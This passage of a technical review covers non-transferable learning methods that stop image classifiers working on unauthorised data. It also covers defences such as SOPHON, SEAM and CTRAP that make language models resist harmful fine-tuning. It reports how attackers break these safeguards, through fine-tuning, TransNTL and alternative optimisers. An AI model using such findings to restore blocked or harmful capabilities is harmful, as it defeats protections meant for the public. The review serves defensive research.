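Source-only NTL matched or slightly beat target-specified NTL on average drop in three of the five rows, even though it sees no blocked data. It also worked on the pair where an ordinary classifier transfers best. An ordinary classifier trained on MNIST-M scored 97.0% on MNIST, since the two collections contain the same digits. Source-only NTL reduced this to 14.7%, close to the 11.7% that target-specified NTL reached with real MNIST images. Accuracy on the permitted collection never fell by more than 2.2 percentage points.

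The exception is SYN-D. With SYN-D as the permitted data, an ordinary classifier scored 60.4% on MNIST. Source-only NTL reduced this only to 39.2%, while target-specified NTL reduced it to 10.7%. Runs varied by only about one point, so the 39.2% was not due to an unlucky run.

It's unclear why MNIST wasn't blocked. The plainness of its digits doesn't seem to explain it, even if a generator trained on cluttered backgrounds never makes anything so plain. The same classifier dropped to 9.5% on USPS, which is also fairly plain, and the classifier trained on the varied backgrounds of MNIST-M did fail on MNIST. A defender who had only SYN-D images could not have predicted which collection would remain unblocked.

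Source-only NTL reduced permitted accuracy least on MNIST (not at all) and SYN-D (by 0.3 points), which also had the two smallest average drops. This may be a warning sign that the generated images had less effect on those classifiers overall, but five classifiers are too few to establish a pattern.

### How the average is calculated

The average drop for each row combines results from four collections, and the method of averaging matters. With MNIST permitted, the individual results were:

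| Blocked collection | Ordinary classifier | Source-only NTL | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 86.4% | 13.8% | 84.0% |
| SVHN | 33.3% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| MNIST-M | 57.4% | 13.4% | 76.7% |
| SYN-D | 35.7% | 11.0% | 69.2% |

The ordinary accuracies add up to 212.8 and the source-only ones to 59.0. The published average of 72.27% is the drop in these sums:

$$\frac{212.8-59.0}{212.8}=0.7227$$

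Averaging the four relative drops instead gives 66.9%. The two figures differ because the first weights each collection by its starting accuracy. USPS, which started at 86.4%, counts 2.6 times as much as SVHN, which started at 33.3%, and the method worked best on USPS.

Neither figure shows how little accuracy on SVHN fell. An ordinary classifier beat guessing on SVHN by 23.3 points, and the source-only classifier still beat it by 10.8 points, so almost half of the advantage remained. In the SYN-D row, the four remaining accuracies average 20.2%, but the classifier still got 39.2% of MNIST images right.

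A defender should therefore report the highest accuracy the model retains on any blocked domain, as well as any average. A model that fails on envelopes may still be useful to someone who wants to read house numbers. An attacker can also try the model on several kinds of data and keep whichever works, so the highest remaining accuracy is a better guide than the average to what they can get out of it.

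### Choosing settings without blocked data

Source-only training needs no blocked data, but it's difficult for the defender to choose good settings without seeing their effect on such data. Wang and colleagues varied the two factors of 0.1 in the objective, one at a time, from 0.01 to 0.5. With MNIST permitted, average accuracy on the other four collections varied moderately, between 9.4% and 19.0%.

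The factor on the distance between representations made more difference on VisDA, which has two collections of images showing the same twelve categories of object. With a factor of 0.1, the classifier scored 95.7% on the permitted collection and 14.6% on the blocked one. With a factor of 0.01, it scored 96.5% and 32.5%. Of the five values tested, 0.01 gave the highest permitted accuracy and the weakest block. A defender without blocked data could measure only permitted accuracy, and would have picked the worst value by relying on it.

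With the usual settings, source-only NTL worked well on images of objects. On VisDA, with a different network, an ordinary classifier scored 45.2% on the collection it had not trained on. Source-only NTL reduced this to 11.3% and target-specified NTL to 8.9%. When either of two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 or STL-10, was permitted, accuracy on the other fell to about 10%. Each of these tests blocked only one collection, so they offered fewer chances to find a weak spot than the tests on digits did.

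### Permitting only images with a patch

Wang and colleagues also used the generator for a stricter kind of block, in which the classifier works only on permitted images that carry an authorisation patch. The patch is a faint pattern across the whole image, made by adding a fixed amount to the red value of every pixel in an even row or an even column, which is about three quarters of the pixels. The amount is 20 out of 255 for MNIST, USPS and SVHN, and 80 for MNIST-M and SYN-D.

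The permitted domain now consists of patched images from the permitted collection. The blocked domain consists of the same images without the patch, plus the generated images with and without it. Part of the blocked domain is therefore real data, which the defender has in full.

The classifiers had accuracies between 88.9% and 98.9% on the patched images they were meant to accept. Each classifier also received nine kinds of image it was meant to reject: the other four collections with the patch, and all five collections without it. Average accuracy on these ranged from 9.1% to 19.2%. The highest accuracy on any one kind was 42.7%, when the classifier trained on patched MNIST-M images received patched MNIST images.

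The patch improved some results and worsened others. Without it, source-only NTL reduced the MNIST-M classifier's accuracy on MNIST to 14.7%, but with it the classifier scored 42.7% on patched MNIST. For the SYN-D classifier, the patch lowered MNIST accuracy from 39.2% to about 10%, whether or not the MNIST images were patched. That classifier still got 33.7% of unpatched SYN-D images right, so these replaced MNIST as the images it blocked least well. The worst result on photographs was similar, with a classifier for patched CIFAR-10 images scoring 42.3% on patched STL-10 images.

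Wang and colleagues argue that an accuracy of 42.7% would discourage people from using the classifier. It may well discourage someone who wants to read digits, since an ordinary classifier gets 97.0% on the same collection. But 42.7% is more than four times the accuracy of guessing, and the model might be a good enough starting point for a misuser who can tolerate errors or plans to fine-tune it anyway.

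The patch also works a bit like a password. A company that runs the classifier on its own servers can add the patch to approved images and keep the pattern secret. If it publishes the weights, legitimate users need the pattern too, and any of them can add it to any image. Wang and colleagues left making the patch hard to forge for future work. A legitimate user who forgets to add the patch gets useless answers on permitted images, which is false triggering.

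### Fine-tuning the blocked classifier

The accuracies so far are for classifiers as released, before any further training. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned some target-specified classifiers, which they had trained to fail on patched images so that an owner could prove a model was theirs. After 200 passes, mostly on 30% of the permitted training data, accuracy on patched images was still below 17%. But someone who wants to misuse a model would fine-tune it on blocked data.

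Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Non-transferable Pruning*. They retrained target-specified NTL on the same five digit collections, fine-tuned all the weights on varying amounts of labelled data from the blocked collection, and trained networks from scratch on the same amounts for comparison. In all twenty pairings of permitted and blocked collections, the NTL classifier did better overall across the range of data sizes than the network trained from scratch, so the attacker still gained from starting with the supposedly blocked model.

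In one case with MNIST permitted and USPS blocked, fine-tuning on a tenth of the data brought USPS accuracy to between 60% and 79%, depending on the learning rate. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' earlier finding that a fine-tuned NTL model did as well as an unprotected one.

Both groups tested classifiers that had trained on real blocked samples. A source-only classifier has less information about what to block, and its training doesn't simulate fine-tuning either, so there is little reason to expect it to resist fine-tuning better. The digit results therefore support, at most, a claim about users who run the model without changing its weights.

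### What the generator cannot make

Every generated image has one of the permitted labels. A generator trained on digits can make a seven with odd strokes or colours, but it has no label for the letter K, and its loss rises when the discriminator stops recognising the digit. Someone who wanted to read licence plates would also need letters, so they would attach a new output layer and train it. None of the digit experiments measures how well that would work.

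Training on generated images also can't block new tasks. It teaches the classifier to name the wrong digit, but not to discard other information, such as clues to who wrote the digit. An attacker who wanted to identify writers could even use images from the permitted domain, where the classifier has learned to keep its representations useful.

The method's distance measure is also limited because the discriminator learns its representations from permitted images alone, so they may barely reflect differences that never occur among those images. If a factory's photographs of machine parts are all taken in ordinary light, for example, training gives the discriminator no incentive to learn what distinguishes an ordinary photograph from an infrared one. The generator can then reach every required distance without producing anything that resembles an infrared image, and the factory would have no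 evidence of whether a classifier trained on the generator's output fails on infrared photographs.

The evidence is also early and comes from simple images with ten or twelve classes. Hong and colleagues later benchmarked NTL methods on more complex image collections and found that the methods struggled to block one domain without damaging performance on the other, even when trained on real samples from the blocked domain.

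The generator can move an image away from the permitted data gradually, because a picture with slightly brighter pixels is still a picture. Text has no equally small step from one word to another, and inserting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues expected that data other than images would need different generation methods and that these could be hard to develop. They also left open whether one could restrict a language model to certain tasks. The source-only methods that Hong and colleagues reviewed in 2025 were all still for images.

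## Other ways to make stand-in data from what the defender has

Later source-only methods either extend the image generator or don't use it. They change the style of permitted images, give those images different weights, or recover images from the trained model. Each method assumes something about how unseen data will differ from permitted data.

### Random styles

Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) is a technique for giving one image the style of another. An image network processes a picture through many channels, each of which responds to a different pattern, such as edges at a certain angle. AdaIN treats the mean and spread of each channel's values as the image's style and replaces them:

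$$\text{AdaIN}(h)=\sigma'\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\mu'$$

Here $h$ stands for the channel's values, $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ for their mean and standard deviation, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ for the new ones. If a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6, halving the standard deviation and moving the mean to 10 gives 9, 10 and 11. The largest value is still in the same place, but the channel's overall strength and contrast have changed.

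Two methods, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, add random noise to this step to produce images in random styles. According to the survey by Hong and colleagues, both methods train the classifier to fail on these images as well as on images from the original generator. When real blocked samples are available, CUTI-domain also makes a middle domain of images that combine the style of permitted images with the content of blocked ones, according to *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024). It trains the classifier to fail on these images too.

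*Say No to Freeloader* (2024), which introduced CUPI-domain, includes tests on tuberculosis images both with and without samples of the blocked domain. Random styles are a reasonable stand-in if the unseen images show similar things in similar positions but with different colours, contrast or texture. They change only each channel's mean and spread, so they can't show a machine part from behind.

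### Keeping the content and changing the style

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) state the assumption about style explicitly in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*. Their method, H-NTL, treats every image as having two hidden causes: content, such as the shape of a camel, which determines the correct label, and style, such as the background, which determines the domain.

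Their example is a wildlife park that trains a classifier on photos of wild camels and sheep and doesn't want a zoo to use it. If all the camels are photographed in desert and all the sheep on grass, the classifier may learn to recognise the backgrounds instead of the animals. It would then fail at the zoo, as intended, but it would also fail on a wild camel standing on grass.

To avoid this, H-NTL first trains two encoders, networks that summarise an image as a list of numbers. The content encoder's summary has to predict the label, the style encoder's summary has to predict the domain, and a third network has to rebuild the image from both. The final classifier $f$ then learns by minimising

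$$L=\lVert f(x_P)-c(E_C(x_P))\rVert^2+\lVert f(x_B)-c(E_S(x_B))\rVert^2$$

where $E_C$ and $E_S$ are the content and style encoders and $c$ is the label classifier from the first stage. On a permitted image $x_P$, $f$ copies the prediction that $c$ makes from the content. On a blocked image $x_B$, it copies what $c$ makes of the style alone, which should reveal little about the label. Both terms shrink towards zero as training succeeds, so H-NTL doesn't need the cap that the original objective put on the blocked loss.

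Without real blocked images, the researchers make substitutes by strong augmentation, applying ten kinds of change to the permitted images, including blurring, sharpening and solarising (inverting the brighter pixels). They treat the results as the blocked domain. This is much simpler than training a generator, but someone has to decide which changes preserve the content. Blurring a photograph of a camel is safe enough, but fine texture in a chest X-ray may be evidence of disease, so blurring could remove content along with style.

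Hong, Wang and colleagues compared source-only H-NTL with the original generator, which they ran from its released code. The table gives accuracy on the blocked collection, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give about 8% on VisDA, which contains 12 kinds of object, 1.5% on Office-Home, which contains 65, and 10% on the rest.

| Permitted → blocked | Image width | Ordinary classifier | Original generator | H-NTL |
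|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M → MNIST | 32 pixels | 97.5% | 22.9% | 13.4% |
| SVHN → SYN-D | 32 | 50.3% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 32 | 55.3% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 32 | 61.6% | 63.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 64 | 67.6% | 47.2% | 9.8% |
| VisDA, training → validation | 32 | 22.4% | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| VisDA, training → validation | 64 | 35.6% | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Office-Home, products → clip art | 32 | 23.6% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
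| Office-Home, products → clip art | 64 | 31.6% | 27.0% | 16.0% |

H-NTL blocked better in every row. The weak results are on Office-Home, where 16.0% accuracy is still about ten times the rate of guessing, and on CIFAR-10 at 32 pixels, where the classifier kept most of its ability on STL-10. Hong, Wang and colleagues attribute the second failure to the low resolution, since the same method reduced the classifier to guessing on the same photographs at 64 pixels. Training on real STL-10 images at 32 pixels, H-NTL lowered accuracy to 28.1%, a better but still incomplete block.

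A defender with only CIFAR-10 couldn't have told that the block failed at 32 pixels and succeeded at 64. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.1% to 76.3% at 32 pixels but stayed at 86.6% at 64 pixels. A defender who took the drop as a sign that the block was having an effect would have chosen the wrong classifier.

### Giving permitted images different weights

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, make no new images at all. Their method, DSO, uses the permitted images twice, once with the correct labels and once with wrong ones. For a batch of $n$ images, it minimises

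$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+K(D)\,\max_{u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i+1)$$

where $y_i+1$ is the next class on the list, so that a seven gets the label "8". The weights $u_i$ add up to 1, and the method chooses them to make the second sum as large as possible. They have to stay within a set distance of equal weights, which it measures as

$$D=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n\,u_i-1)^2$$

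Suppose a batch has four images whose losses on the wrong labels are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the largest allowed distance is 0.1. With equal weights of 0.25, the second sum is 3.5. The worst weights within the distance are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which raise the sum to 4.0. They give more weight to the images whose wrong labels are furthest from the classifier's predictions. The factor $K(D)$ equals $D$ up to 0.2 and 1 above that, so the wrong labels add $0.1\times4.0=0.4$ to the total. With equal weights they would add nothing, because $D$ would be zero.

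The two sums train the model to give opposite answers for the same images. DSO draws two batches at each step to steady the training, according to the *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023).

DSO assumes that a defender needs to worry only about data close to the permitted domain, since ordinary classifiers already do badly on distant data. In an example from Wang, Chi and colleagues, a classifier trained on the photo collection VOC scored 91% on a second collection, Caltech, but 51% on a third, LabelMe. They consider it unnecessary to block LabelMe, but 51% might be good enough for a misuser who has nothing better.

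The bigger limitation is that DSO treats data as "close" only if it can be made by reweighting the permitted images, so it can't add new ones. For example, no set of weights will turn ordinary photographs into infrared ones. The paper's guarantee for more distant data has the same restriction, since it assumes that every unseen input could also have occurred in the permitted domain. Wang, Chi and colleagues note that another measure, the Wasserstein distance, might allow new inputs but is practical to compute only in restricted cases.

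DSO weakened classifiers on other collections, though usually by much less than H-NTL did in its own tests. On the five collections of digits, the average drop relative to an ordinary classifier was between 17.8% and 35.0%. It was 12% when CIFAR-10 was permitted and 25% when STL-10 was. The largest drops, between 30.0% and 64.5%, were on Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera.

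The researchers also picked 16 cases in which an ordinary classifier scored more than 80% on the blocked collection. They counted a block as successful if it cut that score below 70% while permitted accuracy stayed high. DSO succeeded in 15 cases and the original generator in 4. But the 70% limit is generous, because a classifier trained on SYN-D counted as successfully blocked on USPS with 69.5% accuracy, nearly seven times the rate of guessing.

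They tried a variant for defenders who have blocked images but no labels for them. With SLR photographs permitted and webcam photographs blocked, source-only DSO left 40.1% accuracy on the webcam images. The variant left 36.9% with a fifth of the available webcam images, 10.3% with three fifths and 4.8% with all of them. In this case, a small sample of real data helped little, but a larger one helped greatly even without labels.

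### Three sets of results for one generator

H-NTL and DSO each ran the original generator as a comparison, so three groups have now tested it on some of the same pairs of collections, with very different results. In each cell, the first figure is for an ordinary classifier and the second is for the blocked one.

| Permitted → blocked | Original paper | H-NTL paper | DSO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
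| MNIST-M → MNIST | 97.0% → 14.7% | 97.5% → 22.9% | 96.4% → 53.1% |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 60.4% → 39.2% | 55.3% → 14.4% | 88.0% → 84.4% |

All three groups used the same kind of network, VGG-11, and both later groups say they used the original code. Each later group was promoting its own method and may have taken less care with the comparison. That can't be the whole explanation, because the generator did much better on SYN-D in the H-NTL paper than in the original one. Even the ordinary classifiers trained on SYN-D, which don't use the generator, differ by more than 30 points on MNIST, so something else in the training or the data differed.

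These differences make it hard to rank the methods across papers. H-NTL and DSO each beat the generator in the papers that introduced them, but none of these papers compares the two directly. The differences are also a problem for anyone who wants to use the generator. A defender who has only SYN-D images and follows the published recipe might get a model that classifies 14% of MNIST digits correctly or one that classifies 84%, and would have no MNIST digits to test it on.

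### Working from the trained model alone

Sometimes the defender doesn't have the permitted data. A hospital may have deleted patients' scans after training, or a company may want to restrict a model it got from someone else. MAP, the method of Peng and colleagues, has a version for this case that starts with only the trained classifier.

It first trains a generator to turn random numbers into images that the classifier labels confidently and that produce strong responses inside it. These stand in for the missing permitted data. A second generator reproduces earlier images, so that training doesn't lose them as new ones appear. A third changes the images to make a stand-in for the blocked domain, and learns partly by minimising

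$$L_{\text{MI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}s_{ii}-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $s_{ij}$ is the logarithm of an estimated probability, which scores how well the classifier's internal representation of image $i$ before the change predicts its representation of image $j$ after the change. The formula estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The estimate is high when an image's original representation predicts its own changed version much better than it predicts the changed versions of other images. Minimising the estimate makes the changed images less like the originals. A second loss keeps the average representation of each class close to where it was, so that a changed seven still counts as a seven. Like the original generator, MAP varies the direction of change by freezing different layers.

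Finally, MAP keeps the model's weights fixed and blocks the stand-in domain by learning a mask that switches some of them off. Peng and colleagues suppose that certain weights matter mainly for certain domains, so that removing the right ones would hurt performance on the blocked domain and spare the permitted one.

With no data, this worked only partly. Across four digit collections, accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points on the blocked collections and 5.4 points on the permitted one. The best result came with MNIST permitted, where accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 67.5% to 14.7%. The worst came with MNIST-M permitted and MNIST blocked, where accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.8% to 94.8%.

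The result for SVHN shows how a summary score can make a poor block look acceptable. With SVHN as the permitted collection, accuracy on it fell by 15.2 points, while accuracy on the three blocked collections fell by an average of only 9.7. Peng and colleagues score a block by dividing the relative drop on permitted data by the relative drop on blocked data, and count anything below 1 as protection. The score for SVHN is $16.6/18.2=0.91$, which passes because accuracy on the blocked collections started lower, so their smaller drop in points was a larger relative drop.

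MAP also has a "source-free" version, which needs no permitted data but still requires unlabelled samples of the blocked domain.

### When the generated shift misses the real one

The four approaches cover different kinds of change.

| Approach | What the defender needs | Change it covers | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random styles (CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain) | Labelled permitted images and a trained generator | New colour, contrast and texture | New viewpoints and shapes |
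| Strong augmentation (H-NTL) | Labelled permitted images and a list of changes that keep the label | Changes on the list, or close to them | Changes nobody thought to list |
| Different weights (DSO) | Labelled permitted images | A different mix of the same kinds of image | Images unlike any permitted one |
| Recovered images with a mutual-information penalty (MAP) | The trained classifier | Changes around images the classifier responds to | Differences the classifier never learned to represent |

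Research on single-domain generalisation makes similar images for the opposite purpose, which is to train a model on one domain so that it works on others it has never seen. In *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) list ways an image can vary without changing what it shows, such as brightness, viewpoint and colour. For each training image, they pick several of these at random, choose a strength for each and apply them one after another.

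Applying several changes to one image covers much more than applying one at a time. Ten kinds of change can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. But if viewpoint isn't among the ten, no combination of them will show an object from a new angle. Chen and colleagues warn that a model's performance may fall sharply when the expanded training data don't approximate the real target.

On images unlike the generated data, a model tends to behave much as it would have after ordinary training. Its accuracy on those images may be too low for someone who wants it to work there, or too high for someone who wants it to fail. The second problem occurred with the CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 52.7% accuracy on STL-10 at 32 pixels.

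The H-NTL experiments show how closely related the two tasks are. When Hong, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on real blocked images but removed the instruction to copy their style, it got better at the blocked domain, reaching 39.1% accuracy on Office-Home clip art, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary classifier. With the instruction in place, training on the same images reduced accuracy to 6.7%. The extra data give the classifier information about the blocked domain, and the training objective determines whether that information improves or degrades its performance there.

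The defender can therefore use the research on generalisation for ideas about how images vary. But researchers in that field can usually test on the unseen domains afterwards and find the gaps. A defender without examples of the misuse has to argue instead that the list of changes is complete enough, or collect some other domain to test it on.

### Text and models of images and text

Ten of the eleven methods in the survey by Hong and colleagues are for images. The exception is UNTL, a text classification method that Zeng and Lu published in 2022. It keeps the classifier accurate on permitted text while increasing the maximum mean discrepancy between the classifier's representations of permitted and blocked text. It also trains a second, small classifier to identify a text's domain from those representations. Both classifiers learn together, so the representations change to make the domain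 easier to identify.

UNTL needs only unlabeled samples of the blocked domain, but it doesn't help a defender who has no samples. For example, a company that wants a classifier to work on product reviews but not on private messages needs some private messages, but doesn't have to pay anyone to label them. The tests of CUPI-domain on Amazon reviews and audio recordings in *Say No to Freeloader* also used real samples of the blocked domain.

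Parts of the image methods might still carry over to text. DSO only reweights existing examples, so it never has to edit sentences. Its formula doesn't require images, but the DSO paper tests it only on images, and "the next class on the list" has no obvious equivalent for a model that writes whole paragraphs.

Strong augmentation is harder to transfer to language models, even if a defender could rewrite permitted text in other styles without changing its meaning. Style in text includes dialect, formality and spelling, which vary among legitimate users. A model that learned to fail on informal rewrites of permitted questions would also fail for legitimate users who write informally. A photograph classifier in a factory can treat a new style as suspicious because the factory controls its cameras, but a language model's developer doesn't control how people write.

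*Authorize-on-Demand* (2026), a more recent paper on changing the authorised domains of models that combine images and text, also reports results that depend on real samples. The results are for target-specified NTL on CLIP with the Office-31 pictures. Accuracy on SLR photographs fell from 87.5% to 10.0% when Amazon pictures were permitted. But it fell only from 92.5% to 91.3% when webcam photographs were permitted, although training had used real SLR photographs. The two cameras took pictures of similar objects, and the model evidently didn't learn to treat them differently. Generated samples are unlikely to separate two domains when real ones fail to. Hong and colleagues describe blocking across different kinds of data, such as text and images, as largely unexplored.

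### What NTLBench measured

Because each group tests its method in its own way, Hong and colleagues built a common benchmark, NTLBench, alongside their survey. It includes five methods (the original NTL, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain), nine datasets with more than 116 domain pairs in total, five network families and fifteen attacks. Together these allow more than 40,000 combinations.

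The main benchmark results come from a small part of that range. They use one network, pair each domain in a dataset only with the next one on the list, and test attacks only on CIFAR and STL. All the results are target-specified, because every classifier trained on real samples of the domain it had to fail on. Hong and colleagues review source-only methods in the survey, but the main results include no source-only scores, and DSO and MAP are not among the five methods.

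Even the choice of settings depended on blocked data. For each method, the researchers tried five values of its settings and kept the one with the best overall score on held-back images from both domains. The score is

$$\text{OA}=\frac{\text{SA}+(100-\text{TA})}{2}$$

where SA is accuracy on the permitted domain and TA is accuracy on the blocked one. A source-only defender can't compute TA, so the benchmark gives an optimistic picture of what the same methods would do in their hands.

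An ordinary classifier averaged 83.0% on the permitted domain across the nine datasets, while the five methods averaged between 69.6% (CUPI-domain) and 79.0% (H-NTL). CUTI-domain had the best balance overall. The methods did worst on DomainNet, a large collection that includes photographs, sketches and paintings. The ordinary classifier scored 45.6% on the permitted domain there and only 9.9% on the blocked one, for an overall score of 67.9. None of the five methods matched that overall score. H-NTL came closest with 65.6, while CUPI-domain scored 50.3 because it classified less than 1% of images correctly in either domain.

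TransNTL is the attack that matters most for source-only training, because it needs no blocked data. The attacker slightly perturbs a small set of permitted images and trains the model to give the same predictions on them as on the originals. With a tenth of the permitted data, this raised accuracy on the blocked domain from 9.9–24.8% to 44.3–63.7% across all five methods. Attackers who had unlabeled blocked images did about as well, reaching 42.1–63.8% with the most effective technique against each method.

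The TransNTL attack, like strong augmentation, uses altered permitted images. A source-only defender trains the model to fail on such images, and an attacker with some permitted images can make similar ones and train the model to succeed on them. NTLBench tested TransNTL only on classifiers whose training included real blocked samples. A classifier that learned its block only from altered permitted images may well be easier to restore, since the attacker can produce nearly everything the defender used.

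## Building a proxy dataset to block harmful fine-tuning

Training a model to fail on generated data can also make it fail on other data when it is used as released. To resist fine-tuning, the model must also respond badly to later training, and a defender can't tell from its weights whether it will. Deng and colleagues know of no formula that reliably predicts how well a model will do after fine-tuning. Defenders therefore usually simulate the attack. They train the model on harmful examples, or work out what such training would do, and adjust the weights in response. This requires examples like the ones an attacker would use.

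To rehearse harmful fine-tuning, defenders collect a proxy dataset rather than alter permitted data. Someone who wants a chatbot to write scam messages will train it on scam messages, which defenders can't produce by restyling permitted data such as recipes. Blocking everything outside the permitted data would also make a general model break whenever someone trained it on something new.

### Rehearsing the attack with SOPHON

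SOPHON, the method of Deng and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of training. In one, it copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on 50 batches of proxy data, as an attacker would. After every batch it measures how well the copy does on other proxy examples. It then adds up the measurements and changes the original weights so that future copies will do worse:

$$L_{\text{FTS}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{i,k}\,\ell_{\alpha}\big(f_i^{k};T_i\big)$$

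Here $f_i^k$ is the copy after $k$ steps of simulated attack $i$, $T_i$ is the proxy data used to score it, and $\gamma_{i,k}$ is a weight. For a classifier, the loss $\ell_\alpha$ is one of the two described earlier. In the other kind of training, SOPHON lowers the ordinary loss on permitted data so that the model keeps its original ability.

Each simulated attack draws its learning rate from five values between 0.000001 and 0.01 and its batch size from five values between 50 and 250. It starts from either the whole model or the model with a new output layer. An exact calculation would have to track how a change in the original weights affects all 50 later steps. That takes a lot of computation, so SOPHON uses an approximation that ignores those effects.

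Deng and colleagues tested whether SOPHON could block fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using a classifier they had trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easy classes. After 20 passes of fine-tuning all its weights, the protected model reached 15.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected model and 62.7% for a network trained from scratch. Protection lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%.

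The block weakened when the attacker used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The main test used Momentum, which applies one learning rate to every weight. Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam adapt the step size for each weight, and with these the protected model was still improving after 20 passes. Deng and colleagues continued for another 30:

| Optimiser | Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Standard deviation |
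|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 49.8% | 32.4 points |
| Adadelta | 78.8% | 0.6 |
| Adam | 75.6% | 1.6 |

Adagrad's results varied widely, so some runs probably broke the block while others stayed near 10%. Adadelta and Adam broke it consistently and ended 10 to 13 points above training from scratch.

An unfamiliar optimiser can't fully explain this, because the simulated attacks had used Adam too. The length of the attack may matter more. Deng and colleagues count 250 steps per pass, so 50 passes come to 12,500 steps, while each simulated attack lasted only 50 steps. By the two measures that Henderson and colleagues proposed for task blocking, the defence failed on data, because the attacker got more out of the same examples than training from scratch would have. It succeeded on computation, because the attacker needed 40 to 50 passes, while training from scratch took three or four.

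SOPHON also works on image generators, where the proxy needs no labels. Deng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to make images by predicting the noise added to them. They trained it on small photographs of objects and blocked it from learning to generate faces, using pictures of celebrities as the proxy. To make it fail on faces, they trained it to predict that the images contained no noise. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on faces, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The unprotected model reached 0.457 after one pass.

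### Using harmful text to break a language model

The earlier defences for language models try to remove harmful knowledge or make it hard to relearn. RMU and RepNoise push the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. TAR adapts Henderson and colleagues' method to large language models by simulating fine-tuning on harmful data and raising the loss that remains afterwards.

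*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how long the effect of removing harmful knowledge lasts. It protected one Llama 2 model with RepNoise and another with NPO, which trains a model away from harmful answers, then fine-tuned both on 500 harmful examples. Both resisted at first, but after about 400 steps they were roughly as harmful as an unprotected model. The paper attributes this to the general abilities that removal leaves intact, because a model that can still reason and learn from examples can relearn the harmful task without its old knowledge of it.

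Several methods from 2025 let the attacker make progress on the harmful task but are designed so that this progress destroys the model. They differ in how they use the proxy data.

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang, uses it to set harmful and benign training against each other. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful prompts and answers, and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM lowers the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

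$$L_{\text{sd}}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

An attacker lowers the harmful loss by moving the weights a small distance against $g_a$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, this changes the benign loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}}\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the attacker's step lowers the benign loss by 0.05, so the model also gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. If the similarity is −0.5, the same step raises the benign loss by 0.05. This calculation covers only one small step because both gradients change as the weights move, so whether the damage continues has to be tested experimentally.

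The full objective has two more terms that depend on the proxy:

$$L=L_{\text{ul}}+\alpha L_{\text{up}}+\beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

The unlearning loss $L_{\text{ul}}$ falls as the model gets worse at producing the harmful answers. An attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps to recover those answers, and these steps damage the model. The utility loss $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to respond to the same harmful prompts with refusals. Wang, Zhu and Wang set the weight $\alpha$ on the utility loss to 1 and the weight $\beta$ on the gradient term to 0.01. Without the gradient term, attacks no longer did much damage to the model's general ability.

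Llama 2 models with and without SEAM's protection were attacked by fine-tuning them on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates. At the lowest rate, the unprotected model's harmfulness score, which is based on how strongly a classifier rates its answers as harmful, rose to 47.3%, while the SEAM model's was 2.6%. At the highest rate, the unprotected model scored 79.5% and the SEAM model scored zero, but the SEAM model's zero-shot score, its average result on four standard tests, had also fallen from about 51% to 26.6%. After strong attacks, the SEAM model answered prompts with strings of commas and words like "to" and "the".

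Wang, Zhu and Wang consider a model compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its zero-shot score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison compromised Llama 2, but two of their results for other models meet the definition. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 17.5% and a zero-shot score of 40.4% at one learning rate. At a different learning rate, a model with 8 billion parameters had scores of 12.6% and 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than their unprotected versions, which had harmfulness scores of about 78%.

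CTRAP uses the harmful data to look one step ahead. It searches for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\ell(\theta;D_{\text{align}})+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-s\,\nabla\ell(\theta;D_{\text{harm}});\,D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The expression $\theta-s\,\nabla\ell(\theta;D_{\text{harm}})$ gives the model's weights after one harmful training step of size $s$. The collapse loss is low if the model with those weights would answer ordinary conversation by repeating one fixed word, such as "error". The other loss trains the model to behave well at its current weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

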